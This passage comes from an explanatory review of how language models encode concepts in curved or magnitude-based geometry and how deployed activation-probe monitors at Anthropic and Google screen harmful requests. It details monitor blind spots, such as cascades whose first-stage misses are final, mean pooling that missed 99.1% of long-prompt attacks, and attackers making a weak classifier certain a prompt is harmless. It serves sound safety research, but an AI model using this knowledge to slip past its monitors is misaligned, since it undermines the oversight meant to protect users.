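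Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) reached a related explanation in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* by training a small network to compress lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The months formed a circle when the network had to compress many words into few dimensions. With more dimensions, the months became perpendicular and the circle disappeared. The paper distinguishes this kind of circle, which comes from separate words that tend to occur together, from one that a network forms because a calculation requires an angle. Days and months in language models could be the first kind, which would explain why GPT-2 has circles that it can't calculate with.

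Neither account explains why leaving the plane might be useful. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, suggest that extra dimensions let later layers compute more with weighted sums. Suppose a value z lies between 0 and 1. If the activation contains only z, a weighted sum can produce only multiples of z plus a constant. If it also contains z² and z³, a weighted sum can produce any cubic function of z. Adding these terms bends the line of points into a curve but makes more properties of z linearly readable. When Modell and colleagues plotted Mistral 7B's representations of days and months in three dimensions, the circles turned out to be loops that weave up and down.

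### Numbers and beliefs on curves

Other ordered concepts lie along curves, which researchers call representation manifolds. Modell and colleagues found colours arranged roughly as on the colour wheel in one of OpenAI's text-embedding models. In GPT-2, they found the years of the twentieth century in order along an open curve, with later years further apart.

Numbers combine several circles. Researchers have found that models encode a number n partly as

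cos(2πn/T) and sin(2πn/T), for T = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100

so that each pair of values repeats every T numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), whose work Feucht and colleagues build on, described the overall shape as a helix, which goes round in circles while also moving along an axis. The 28 neurons in Llama fall into groups that each handle one of these periods.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied a quantity that a model has to estimate, and they call the estimate a belief. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of random numbers from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the true distribution. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700, the activations moved along a smooth, strongly bent curve.

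No single direction describes that whole curve, but a set of linear probes does. The researchers trained one probe for each of nine means, spaced 50 apart, and chose the mean whose probe scored highest. This identified the mean correctly 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. Neighbouring probes pointed in similar directions, and the researchers could estimate a missing probe from those on either side. Yocum and colleagues, who proposed the method, call such a set linear field probes.

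A probe that separated means of 300 and 350, however, became less accurate on pairs further along the curve. A circle shows why. A probe trained to distinguish the points at 0 and 20 degrees learns the circle's direction at 10 degrees. Further round, a step of the same size raises the probe's score by less. At 100 degrees the step doesn't change the score, and beyond that it lowers the score.

### What a linear probe would lose

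A linear probe would miss less about days and months than it would if they lay on a flat, evenly spaced circle. On such a circle, it could pick out only 44 of the 128 possible groups of days, and it couldn't tell which months start a quarter. But the waves Karkada and colleagues list include cos 4θ, which equals 1 for January, April, July and October and −½ for every other month. Using that number alone, a linear probe can perfectly separate the months that start a quarter from the rest.

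The same applies to the days, whose three pairs of waves place them in six dimensions, enough for all 128 groups. The later waves are weaker, so the probe needs cleaner activations to find the quarters than to find the summer. Karkada and colleagues derive a formula for the wave sizes, which gives an a₄ at least one-fourth as large as a₁.

Prieto and colleagues provide some direct evidence that a linear probe can detect a scattered group of months. In their compressed network, a linear decoder recovered which months a passage mentioned with an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be perfect. If a separate weighted sum recovers each month, adding the sums for January, April, July and October gives a linear probe for the months that begin a quarter. That network is far simpler than a language model, so a more convincing test would train a linear probe on a scattered group, such as Monday, Wednesday and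 Friday, in a large model.

A linear probe for time of day should lose very little, because the clock time lies mostly along a single axis outside the circle.

Uncertainty about the day is harder for a linear probe to detect. If all the sentences concern Monday, the probe can measure how far the activation is from the center in Monday's direction. If they concern all seven days equally, the definite sentences form a ring and the uncertain ones form a smaller ring inside it. The two groups have almost the same average, as with the ball inside a shell, so a trained linear probe could barely separate them using that plane. It could still succeed if another direction carries the same information, as the intensity axis of the cone in GPT-2 may do.

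For numbers, the extra circles help a linear probe tell odd from even. On a circle with a period of 10, the odd and even digits alternate and both groups average to the centre, so a linear probe trained on that circle couldn't separate them. The component with a period of 2 does separate them, because cos(πn) is +1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones.

For beliefs, what a linear probe misses depends on its training data. One probe trained on a short stretch of the curve can fail on the rest, while a set of linear probes covers all of it. A developer who trains a single probe on a narrow range of cases could therefore see it fail where the curve bends and wrongly conclude that the concept is absent.

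Prieto and colleagues also found a loss unrelated to circles. In a version of their network with 800 dimensions for 10,000 words, the 522 most frequent words passed their test for linear recovery, while 4,073 others needed a nonlinear decoder. This could matter for harmful intent, which is rare in ordinary text. However, their test required an R² of at least 0.5, which is demanding for a rare word. If a word appears in 1% of passages, and the average linear score for those passages is three within-group standard deviations above the average for the rest, the AUROC is 0.98 but the R² is only 0.08. Many of the words that failed the test might therefore still be easy for a linear probe to detect.

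None of these concepts is a safety concept. Days, months and numbers have a fixed order that shows up in ordinary text, and days and months also repeat in a cycle. Harmful intent has no obvious cycle. Harms can be ordered by seriousness, so if seriousness forms a curve at all, it seems more likely to be an open curve, like the one for historical years, than a loop. Karkada and colleagues found that linear probes could decode the year from word embeddings despite the bends in that curve, and a probe for seriousness might do as well if it were trained on the whole range of seriousness.

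## When do networks store information in magnitude?

The best evidence for magnitude codes comes from small recurrent networks, which can store a list in the same few directions by making each item smaller than the one before. Csordás and colleagues found this "onion" code in networks trained to repeat lists, and neither a linear probe nor an ordinary small neural network could decode it. Most of the evidence from large language models is against magnitude codes. Transformers also discard an activation's overall length before each layer uses it, but this step doesn't remove magnitude along a few directions.

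### A network that repeats lists

A recurrent network reads one token at a time and keeps everything it remembers in a single activation, called its state. Csordás and colleagues used gated recurrent units, a design from 2014 that updates the state by the rule

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × candidate

The candidate is a list of numbers that the network computes from the current token and the old state. The gate z holds a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the state. Where z is 0, the network keeps the old number, and where z is 1, it replaces it with the matching number from the candidate.

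In the repeat task, the network reads up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30, then a marker, and must then repeat the symbols in order. Each symbol it produces becomes its next input. It can't look back at the list, so its state at the marker has to hold the whole list. The researchers trained networks with states of 48 to 1,024 numbers on a million such lists. The smallest networks repeated 95% of new lists perfectly, those with 64 numbers 97%, and the larger ones nearly all.

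The researchers first guessed that the state holds the list by giving each position its own set of directions, as in linear storage. They trained a search procedure to find the best directions for each position and tested the result by swapping. To make the network repeat "b d a c", for example, they would run it on "k d m c" and "b t a r", then copy the part of the second state that lies along the directions for positions 1 and 3 into the first. These swaps produced the expected list every time in networks whose state had 1,024 numbers, but never in networks whose state had 64.

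Swapping neighbouring pairs, such as "b then d", worked well in networks with 256 numbers but hardly ever in the two smallest sizes, which suggests that the smallest networks did not store pairs. Storing pairs would suit a network that sees its own output, because it could look up the b it has just produced and find the d that follows.

The researchers got the idea that worked by looking at the gates. In the largest networks, individual gates shut sharply at different positions, so each part of the state froze holding a different symbol. In networks with a state of 64 numbers, all the gates closed gradually and together. This suggested that the small networks mark a symbol's position by the size of its vector. To test this, the researchers learned one vector for each symbol and a scale for each position. To change the symbol at a position from d to m, they subtracted the vector for d from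 the vector for m, multiplied the difference by that position's scale, and added the result to the state.

| Numbers in the state | Swapping single positions | Swapping pairs | Editing at the position's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

When the researchers fixed the two parameters that tie the scale to the position instead of learning them, the edit worked only 21% of the time in networks with 64 numbers.

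The edit in the last column also works in the largest networks, even though they store each position in its own directions. Csordás and colleagues suggest that the edit can imitate that arrangement because it can scale each number in the state differently and the gates in large networks also close in order. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence for an onion. The stronger evidence is that linear swaps and, as described below, linear probes fail in the small networks.

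### How the gates make an onion

A simplified case with three symbols A, B and C shows how closing gates produce different sizes. Suppose the candidate is just the vector for the current symbol, the state starts at zero, and the gate takes the values 0.9, 0.1 and 0.01. After the first symbol, the state is 0.9A. The second step keeps nine tenths of that and adds a tenth of B, giving 0.81A + 0.1B. After the third step the state is about

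0.80A + 0.10B + 0.01C

If the gate had stayed at 0.5, the result would be 0.125A + 0.25B + 0.5C, with the latest symbol largest. Closing the gate reverses the order, so the symbol the network has to produce first is the largest.

When the network starts to answer, it outputs A, the symbol with the largest magnitude in its state. It then receives A as input and subtracts it, which leaves B as the largest, and repeats this process through the last item. If a symbol appears twice in the list, the network adds the same vector twice at different scales.

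Csordás and colleagues also built a toy version in which each item is 0.4 times the size of the one before. Any factor below 0.5 guarantees that each item is larger than all the later items combined, even if those are all the same symbol. With a factor of 0.4, the later items add up to less than 0.67 times the size of the current one (0.4 + 0.16 + 0.064 + …). All five copies of this toy version repeated the lists perfectly.

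If each item is 0.4 times the size of the one before, the ninth is only 0.00066 times the size of the first. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in language models, the numbers just above 1 are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.00066 to 1 would change nothing. Yet the researchers found that networks learn onions easily in this format, possibly because they spread each item over many numbers in the state.

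### A toy onion and a linear probe

Take lists of three tokens, each either a or b, with scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01 for the three positions. The state records how much a and how much b it contains. There are eight possible lists:

| List | Amount of a | Is a in position 1? | In position 2? | In position 3? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bbb | 0.00 | no | no | no |
| bba | 0.01 | no | no | yes |
| bab | 0.10 | no | yes | no |
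| baa | 0.11 | no | yes | yes |
| abb | 1.00 | yes | no | no |
| aba | 1.01 | yes | no | yes |
| aab | 1.10 | yes | yes | no |
| aaa | 1.11 | yes | yes | yes |

The amount of b is always 1.11 minus the amount of a, so a linear probe that uses both can do no better than a threshold on a alone. A threshold of 0.5 classifies position 1 correctly for all eight lists. For position 2, the correct answer goes no, yes, no, yes as the amount of a rises, so no single threshold works. The best one classifies six of the eight lists correctly, and the AUROC is 0.75. For position 3, the answer changes from each list to the next, and the AUROC falls to 0.63.

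Peeling makes all three positions easy to read. For example, the list aba has 1.01 of a. That is above 0.5, so position 1 holds a. Subtracting 1 leaves 0.01, which is below 0.05, so position 2 holds b. Nothing is subtracted for b, and 0.01 is above 0.005, so position 3 holds a. Each step needs only one threshold, but the second threshold works only after the first subtraction.

How well a linear probe works depends on the question as much as on the code. Suppose a stands for a harmful request and b for a harmless one, and the state records a user's three requests in order. A linear probe would be poor at answering "was the latest request harmful?" But it could answer "was any of the three harmful?" with a threshold of 0.005, because every list except bbb contains at least 0.01 of a. The second question is closer to the one a safety monitor is meant to answer. The margin is small, though,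 and noise of around 0.02 would hide a harmful third request while leaving a harmful first request visible.

### Why a more flexible probe also failed

An ordinary nonlinear probe didn't help much. Csordás and colleagues trained several probes to recover the list from the state at the marker. In networks with 64 numbers, a linear probe recovered 1% of lists and an MLP, a small neural network that predicts all the symbols at once, recovered 4%. A probe designed for onions recovered 97% by repeatedly finding the largest symbol and subtracting that symbol's vector at the right scale. This probe also uses a small neural network to identify each symbol, so the subtraction must account for most of the difference.

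The toy suggests why a single pass is hard. Reading position 1 takes one threshold, position 2 takes three and position 3 takes seven, and the number roughly doubles with each position until it reaches 511 for the ninth. Along a line, the score of a standard MLP with one hidden layer can bend only once per hidden unit. The MLP would therefore need about 510 hidden units to read the ninth position, and training would have to put every bend in the right place. Peeling needs nine thresholds in total. The real state has 64 numbers and 30 symbols, so these counts don't carry over exactly, but the same difficulty probably explains the MLP's 4%.

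In networks with 128 numbers, the linear probe recovered 31% of lists, the MLP 55% and the onion probe 100%. In networks with 512 numbers, the linear probe recovered 97%, so the other probes could recover at most another 3% of lists.

These figures understate how well a linear probe would do on a safety question, because a list counts only if every symbol is right. A probe that read each of nine symbols correctly 60% of the time, independently, would recover only 1% of lists. The first symbol is the largest layer of the onion, and a linear probe may well read it reliably. The MLP result still matters because developers often look for hidden nonlinear information by comparing a linear probe with an MLP. On this network, the linear probe would have recovered 1% of lists and the MLP 4%, and a developer could have concluded that the state hardly contains the list.

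### What makes a network learn one

Lack of space partly explains why a network would store information in magnitude. With 30 symbols and nine positions there are 270 combinations, and giving each its own direction is hard in a state of 64 numbers. An onion representation needs only 30 directions, one for each symbol.

But lack of space alone doesn't make a network store information in magnitude. In a control experiment, Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same sizes that did not receive their own output as input while answering. Without that feedback, a network can't easily tell which item to subtract. With a state of 64 numbers, these networks solved the task completely, slightly better than the ones with onions, and stored the list almost linearly. A linear probe recovered 89% of lists, and swapping pairs worked 95% of the time. The swapping result also answers the objection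 that the search for linear directions in the main experiment might not work in such a small state.

The onion encoding appeared in crowded networks that also read their memory one item at a time. It had a clear advantage only in the smallest networks, which still repeated 95% of lists with feedback but struggled without it.

Csordás and colleagues caution against generalising too quickly. An onion suits a list that the network reads in order or in reverse, but not storage from which it can pick any item at any time. The experiments covered one type of recurrent network and one artificial task. Only the smallest networks relied solely on onions, which might suggest that onions don't matter for large models. The researchers answer that language models hold an enormous number of features in a comparatively small residual stream, so they may be under similar pressure to compress. I find this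 only partly convincing, because their own control networks were just as crowded and used linear storage.

They suspected that similar codes could emerge in transformers and in state-space models, which are newer language models that also carry a memory from token to token. State-space models seem the more natural place to look, because their fixed-size memory creates the same bottleneck as in the repeat task. Nobody seems to have published such a search.

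### What normalisation removes

Transformers treat magnitude differently because of their normalisation layers. Most recent language models use a version called RMSNorm. Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, write it as

RMSNorm(x) = √d · x/‖x‖ ⊙ g

where d is how many numbers the activation has, ‖x‖ is its norm, and g is a learned list of multipliers, one for each number. Before an attention or neural-network step reads the residual stream, this formula rescales the activation to a standard length.

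With all multipliers set to 1, normalisation turns the activation (3, 4) into (0.85, 1.13). Doubling the activation to (6, 8) gives the same result, so the next step receives the same input in both cases. Doubling only the first number gives (6, 4), which becomes (1.18, 0.78). Normalisation therefore removes overall length but keeps the size of one number relative to the rest.

Networks are therefore unlikely to encode a concept as a ball inside a shell, because normalisation would put both groups on the same sphere and the model's next step would have no direct way to use the difference. Length can still have an indirect effect. Normalisation changes only the copy that each step reads, so the residual stream keeps its full length, and the same update changes the direction of a longer activation less. Adding an update of size 1 at a right angle turns an activation of norm 1 by 45 degrees,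 but one of norm 3 by only about 18.

To compare the effects of direction and magnitude, Naihin and Stambler took random pairs of tokens and swapped either the directions of their activations or their norms. Swapping directions changed the model's output probabilities 219 times as much as swapping norms, measured by KL divergence.

Naihin and Stambler mainly study sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as sums of dictionary vectors. An ordinary sparse autoencoder gives a feature a higher score when the activation is longer. Naihin and Stambler made the strength of this effect a learned parameter, ranging from 0 (length has no effect) to 1 (the ordinary effect). In Qwen3-8B, the learned value was 0.26 when all features shared one value. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none exceeded 0.5.

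Ignoring length did not always help. The ordinary autoencoder was 3.5 percentage points better at detecting sentiment, which Naihin and Stambler take as a sign that length carries some information there. Ignoring length also stopped helping in the deep layers of three older models that use LayerNorm, a related method that subtracts the average of the numbers before rescaling them. Naihin and Stambler offer a possible explanation for this but have not tested it.

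### Probes that see only the length

The norm-only probes in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* are a more direct test. Aparin and Gaintseva ran them on four datasets and seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One dataset tests truthfulness, two contain positive and negative reviews, and one contains toxic and harmless comments.

Rescaling the activations to norm 1 changed an ordinary probe's accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. The norm-only probes were 45% to 58% accurate, compared with about 50% for guessing. On the toxic comments, the probes for the largest model, Llama-3.1-70B, were 83.9% accurate on ordinary activations, 84.5% on rescaled ones and 47.1% on the norm alone. On both review datasets, the norm-only probes were 45% to 55% accurate. This is more direct evidence about sentiment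 than Naihin and Stambler's 3.5 points, although the models and datasets differ.

The norm could hardly have carried much information in the Llama and Qwen models. It typically varied by only 6 to 9% between prompts, measured at the last token, three quarters of the way through the model. Gemma-2-9B is a better test because its norms varied by 53%. Its norm-only probes did no better, at 47 to 52%, but its ordinary probes were also the weakest of the seven models on every dataset. The Gemma result shows that norms can vary a great deal without encoding these concepts, but it is weaker evidence about concepts the ordinary probes could barely detect.

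The experiment rules out a simple code in which toxic comments have larger or smaller activation norms than harmless ones, but it doesn't rule out other magnitude codes. A linear probe on a single number is a threshold, so it would miss a concept that appeared at medium norms but not at high or low ones.

A concept can add very little to an activation's overall length. In the slab, one group has a value of 0 on one axis and the other has ±3. If the other values together give the activation a norm of 100, moving from 0 to 3 on that axis raises the norm to only 100.045. This 0.045% change would be lost in the ordinary variation of 6 to 9%. The other two probes would miss the slab as well. Yet normalisation leaves the difference almost intact, with 0 for one group and about 3% of the total length for the other, so the model's next step could use it.

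An onion code would also survive normalisation. In the toy example with three tokens, each list has a different ratio of a to b, and dividing both amounts by the same number doesn't change that ratio. Language models have a real magnitude code of this kind, in which distance from the centre of a circle represents how definite a weekday is. This code occupies a small part of the activation, so a probe that reads only the norm could easily miss it.

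Aparin and Gaintseva's ordinary probes classified between 66% and 84% of the comments correctly. Some of their mistakes could come from toxicity that the model encodes by magnitude, but weak probes and debatable labels would also produce mistakes. Toxicity is also only loosely related to harmful intent. For example, a polite question about how to poison someone is not toxic, and none of the four datasets tests for requests like that.

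### Order in small transformers

*Order by Scale* (2025) reports a magnitude code in a small attention-only transformer, which represents the order of items by their relative sizes in a weighted sum. The paper presents this as the first controlled demonstration of such a mechanism in this kind of transformer. Unlike in an onion representation, only the proportions between the sizes matter.

Suppose the model encodes "A then B" as 0.7A + 0.3B and "B then A" as 0.3A + 0.7B. The amount of A is then 0.7 if A comes first, 0.3 if it comes second and 0 if it is absent. A linear probe can detect whether A comes first by using a threshold of 0.5. But A comes second only at the middle value, 0.3, which a single threshold can't separate from both 0 and 0.7, just as it couldn't isolate position 2 in the toy onion. With three or more possible symbols, the probe still fails even if it also gives weights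 to the other symbols.

A follow-up, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (2026), gives evidence that the sizes affect what this toy model does. The strength of one sparse autoencoder feature correlated at 0.81 with how much more the model attended to the first input than to the second. Scaling that feature made the model swap 49.8% of all its outputs, and 77.8% of those where the feature was active. An analysis that recorded only whether the feature was on or off would have missed this.

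Small transformers don't always use magnitude to keep track of which items belong together. *Additive Relational Bindings in Transformers* (2026) describes a similar two-layer, attention-only model trained to retrieve facts such as "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in London." The model gives each fact an address that is close to the sum of two parts, one for whom the fact is about and one for what kind of fact it is. Linear probes read this address with 100% accuracy. This model has to find a fact by its address, whereas the models in the other two papers copy a pair of symbols in order.

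Both toy magnitude codes, the onion and the weighted pair, record the order of items. A monitor usually only has to detect whether harmful intent is present, which doesn't depend on order. Order would matter more for an AI agent's multi-step plan, if the model held the whole plan in one activation and carried it out in sequence. A harmful third step could then be a much smaller signal than a harmless first step. But a transformer can use attention to retrieve information from everything it has read and written, so it has less need than a recurrent network to store a list in one activation. Each activation also contains thousands of numbers. An onion-coded plan is possible in principle, but so far there is no evidence of one in a large language model.

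## How do deployed systems use linear probes against harmful requests?

Anthropic and Google both use activation probes to screen live conversations. The probe uses little compute, so it checks everything, and a language model examines only the cases the probe flags. Anthropic's published design uses a linear probe, while Google's most accurate probes are nonlinear. In Google's tests, a linear probe missed 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts because of how it combined its token scores. A different rule for combining them reduced the miss rate to 1.7%.

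### Anthropic's linear first stage

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a system that guards Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores each exchange while Claude is writing its answer. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier reads the text. This classifier is a copy of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, that Anthropic fine-tuned for the task. The system then computes

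final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

and refuses if the result is too high.

The probe reads every layer of the model. It joins their activations into one long list and takes a weighted sum, which amounts to adding up one linear probe per layer:

score = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w_L·x_L + b

A linear probe that reads every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token.

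The system smooths the scores so that a single odd token doesn't stop a conversation. During training, it averages the last 16 token scores. In use, it keeps a moving average, which requires storing only one number between tokens. Both averages are weighted sums of linear scores, so the calculation is linear up to this point. The first nonlinear step is the alarm, which goes off if the smoothed score exceeds a threshold anywhere in the exchange.

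Each training label covers a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange can open harmlessly. If two exchanges start with the same words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the predicted probability of harm for those words towards 50%. The researchers therefore weight each token's loss in proportion to e^score, so that the tokens with the highest scores count most. If one token scores −5 and another +3, the second gets 99.97% of the weight. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless with almost no increase in the loss.

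The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get weapons information out of Claude. They set its threshold to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks got a harmful answer past the probe, so it nearly matched the fine-tuned Haiku classifier. The probe could have missed more than 1.4% of the harmful answers, because some attacks may have failed to produce one.

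From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the full system in a shadow deployment, on real traffic in parallel with the existing safeguards. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, a classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. An earlier version, from 2025, had refused 0.38%.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system. They spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning a method that got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions. They found none that worked on all eight. An answer counted as detailed if it was at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

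Finding only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is moderately good evidence that the probe doesn't miss a large class of weapons questions, since some of the attackers would probably have come across it. The figure can't be read as a miss rate, because the researchers counted general methods of attack rather than individual harmful answers, and many attempts would have failed because Claude itself refused.

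### Why a miss in the first stage is final

Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. The second stage can correct the probe's false alarms but not its misses, because it never receives the exchanges that the probe scored as clearly harmless. The system therefore can't catch a larger share of harmful exchanges than the probe passes on.

Setting a low threshold makes up for a probe's weak signal. The deception probe in *AgentDecept* missed most deceptive runs at a 1% false positive rate and none at 5%, so it would be a poor monitor on its own but a good first stage.

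A low threshold does little to catch harmful requests that the probe can't distinguish from harmless ones. Suppose a model encodes one kind of harmful request by magnitude, and the probe's scores for these requests have the same distribution as its scores for harmless ones. If the probe escalates 5.5% of harmless traffic, it also escalates 5.5% of these requests, so the system misses at least 94.5% of them, however good the second classifier is.

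The system can still fail to refuse the few that it escalates, because the probe's score makes up more than half of the final score. Suppose the system refuses when the final score is above 0, and the probe gives an escalated exchange −2. The system will then refuse only if the classifier's score is above 2.4, which corresponds to an estimated 92% probability that the exchange is harmful.

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues studied cascades for detecting requests about biological weapons, in which a weak classifier screens exchanges before a strong one. The cascades cut the computation needed for classification more than tenfold with no significant loss of accuracy. Some did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the first stage removed many exchanges that the second would have flagged wrongly.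 But the researchers cautioned that these results might not hold against real attackers, who could bypass the strong classifier by making the weak one certain that a prompt was harmless.

The 2026 design reduces this problem by scoring the answer as well as the request. If the probe can't detect the harm in a request, it may still detect it as it scores each token Claude writes. A harmful exchange goes undetected only if its smoothed score stays low throughout.

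### Google's four ways to combine tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. By January 2026, Google had used this work to inform probes in user-facing versions of Gemini, although those probes may differ from the tested ones. All the tested probes read a single layer, halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash, and score only the user's input.

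Most of the probes were trained only on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The tests also included very long prompts, with a harmful request before, after or in the middle of large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

The simplest probe uses mean pooling, which averages the linear scores of all the tokens. Suppose a prompt has 900,000 tokens, of which 100 belong to a harmful request and score +5, while the rest score −5. The average is −4.999, so the request has almost no effect on it.

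A moving average gives more weight to recent tokens. The researchers used

average at token t = ½ × score at token t + ½ × average at token t − 1

and took the highest value anywhere in the prompt. In the same example, the moving average rises from −5 to +4.4 within four harmful tokens, so the rest of the prompt no longer matters. The drawback is that every extra token is another chance of a false alarm. If one harmless token in a million sets off the alarm by accident, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

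The other probes first pass each activation through an MLP, which computes several weighted sums, replaces the negative ones with zero, and combines the results in further weighted sums. This lets it read encodings that a linear probe can't. In the slab example, where one group sits at 0 and the other at ±3, two such units are enough:

max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0) = |x|

The result is 0 for one group and 3 for the other.

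An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one, whose weights depend on the activations. For each token, it computes both a score and the weight that score receives, so a well-trained probe can give most of the weight to the few tokens that reveal a harmful request. The probe the researchers selected for further tests takes attention-weighted averages over ten-token windows and uses the highest one.

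| Step | Anthropic's probe | Google's selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one token | Linear, from all layers | Nonlinear (MLP), from one layer |
| Combining nearby tokens | Linear (moving average) | Nonlinear (attention over ten tokens) |
| Scoring the whole text | Nonlinear (alarm at any point) | Nonlinear (highest window) |
| Second stage in the cascade | A fine-tuned language model, mixed with the probe's score | A prompted language model, which decides alone |

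In Google's cascade, the probe classifies prompts that score below a low threshold or above a high one, and a language model classifies the rest. With Gemini 2.5 Flash handling about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide. A harmful request that scores as low as an ordinary harmless one would still fall below the lower threshold, so, as in Anthropic's system, the language model would never check it.

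### Aggregation or curvature?

The table below gives results for the main probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a monitor. The overall error is a weighted average over nine tests, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counting ten times as much as a missed attack.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Benign multi-turn security conversations flagged | Overall error |
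|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 8.2% | 6.2% |
| Linear, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 75.4% | 8.6% |
| Attention over the whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| The same, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Attention over ten-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 19.7% | 2.0% |

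Both linear probes use the same direction w, because Kramár and colleagues train the moving-average probe with mean pooling and switch to the moving average only when they use it. If the model had encoded harmful requests in long prompts in a form that no weighted sum could read, switching to the moving average would not have helped. Part of the improvement comes from flagging more prompts overall, since the moving-average probe also flagged 13.6% of harmless long prompts. But a probe that flagged prompts at random at that rate would have caught about 13.6% of the attacks, and this one caught 98.3%.

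The attention probe results also indicate that the failure on long prompts came from aggregation. These probes use an MLP that can read curved encodings, but the version that spread its attention over the whole prompt missed 87.9% of the long attacks. Training it on long prompts or limiting it to short windows solved most of the problem. A linear probe with a suitable aggregation rule succeeded in the same test.

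A 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues had found the same pattern with Claude. Its mean-pooled linear probe did worse than the smallest language-model classifier tested, which used 0.6% as much compute as the guarded model. The same probe with a moving average did better than a classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model.

The moving-average probe flagged 75.4% of harmless conversations about security, while the selected attention probe flagged 11.5%. The moving-average probe's overall error was also worse than that of mean pooling. Judging by the percentages, the test probably included only 61 harmless conversations, of which the two probes flagged 46 and 7, but that difference is too large to attribute to chance.

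This could mean that the linear probe missed information that a nonlinear one could read. However, the two probes differ in how they process each token and in how they combine tokens, so the comparison can't separate the two causes. A fair test would add attention over ten-token windows to linear token scores, without the MLP. With a moving average that gives half its weight to the latest token, one or two alarming words can be enough to flag a conversation, and a harmless discussion of security is likely to contain a few. Google's researchers also chose the thresholds on short prompts, so they may have been wrong for conversations.

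The linear probes may also have been poorly trained. The linear probe that Kramár and colleagues trained reached a median AUROC of 0.814 on 12 public datasets, compared with 0.944 for an ordinary logistic regression from earlier work. They attribute the gap to training settings designed for much larger probes. The same settings could explain some of the attention probes' advantage on Gemini.

The rule for combining token scores can also let a linear probe detect some concepts encoded by magnitude. Suppose every harmless token has the value 0 on some axis, while in every harmful text half the tokens are at +3 and half at −3. Mean pooling gives 0 for every text, so a linear probe trained on these means learns nothing. But if a probe scores each token as x − 1.5, where x is its value on the axis, every harmful text has some positive scores and no harmless text has any, so an alarm based on the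 highest score would classify every text correctly.

Under ordinary token-by-token training, a constant guess would have a lower loss than this score, as with the slab. Under Anthropic's weighted loss, the tokens at −3 have almost no weight, and the average loss falls to 0.21, well below that of a constant guess. A linear probe trained with that loss could therefore learn to detect this code. Averaging over 16 tokens weakens the effect because positive and negative values partly cancel out. The method also fails if all the tokens in a text are on the same side.

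### What joining the layers might add

Anthropic's probe performed worse when it read fewer layers. Curved encodings could explain this, because a slab that a linear probe can't read at one layer can have a linearly readable copy at a later layer, which a probe on all layers can use. Such a probe is still linear in the activations, but it benefits from the nonlinear steps the model applies between layers.

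More layers can also help when every encoding is linear. Suppose the harmful and harmless groups are two standard deviations apart at each of two layers, with independent noise. One layer gives an AUROC of 0.92 and the two together give 0.98. In a real transformer the gain would be smaller, because neighbouring layers share most of their content and therefore most of their noise. The published result doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Google's researchers did not test probes on all layers and list this as a limitation.

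Joining layers can't help if the concept is unreadable in every layer. But the precaution takes little compute, and it saves developers from guessing which layer makes harmful intent easiest to read.

### What the companies have disclosed since

Newer Claude models kept the two-stage design. SC Media reported in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5's first stage screens the model's internal activations and its second uses a classifier. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, the safeguards against cyberattacks use a probe to screen all traffic and escalate whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A language model's verdict, combined with the probe's, then determines whether the conversation is blocked. Anthropic modelled this on its earlier classifiers but doesn't specify in that description whether the probe is linear. Claude Fable 5.2, released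 on 9 November 2026, also has cybersecurity and biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

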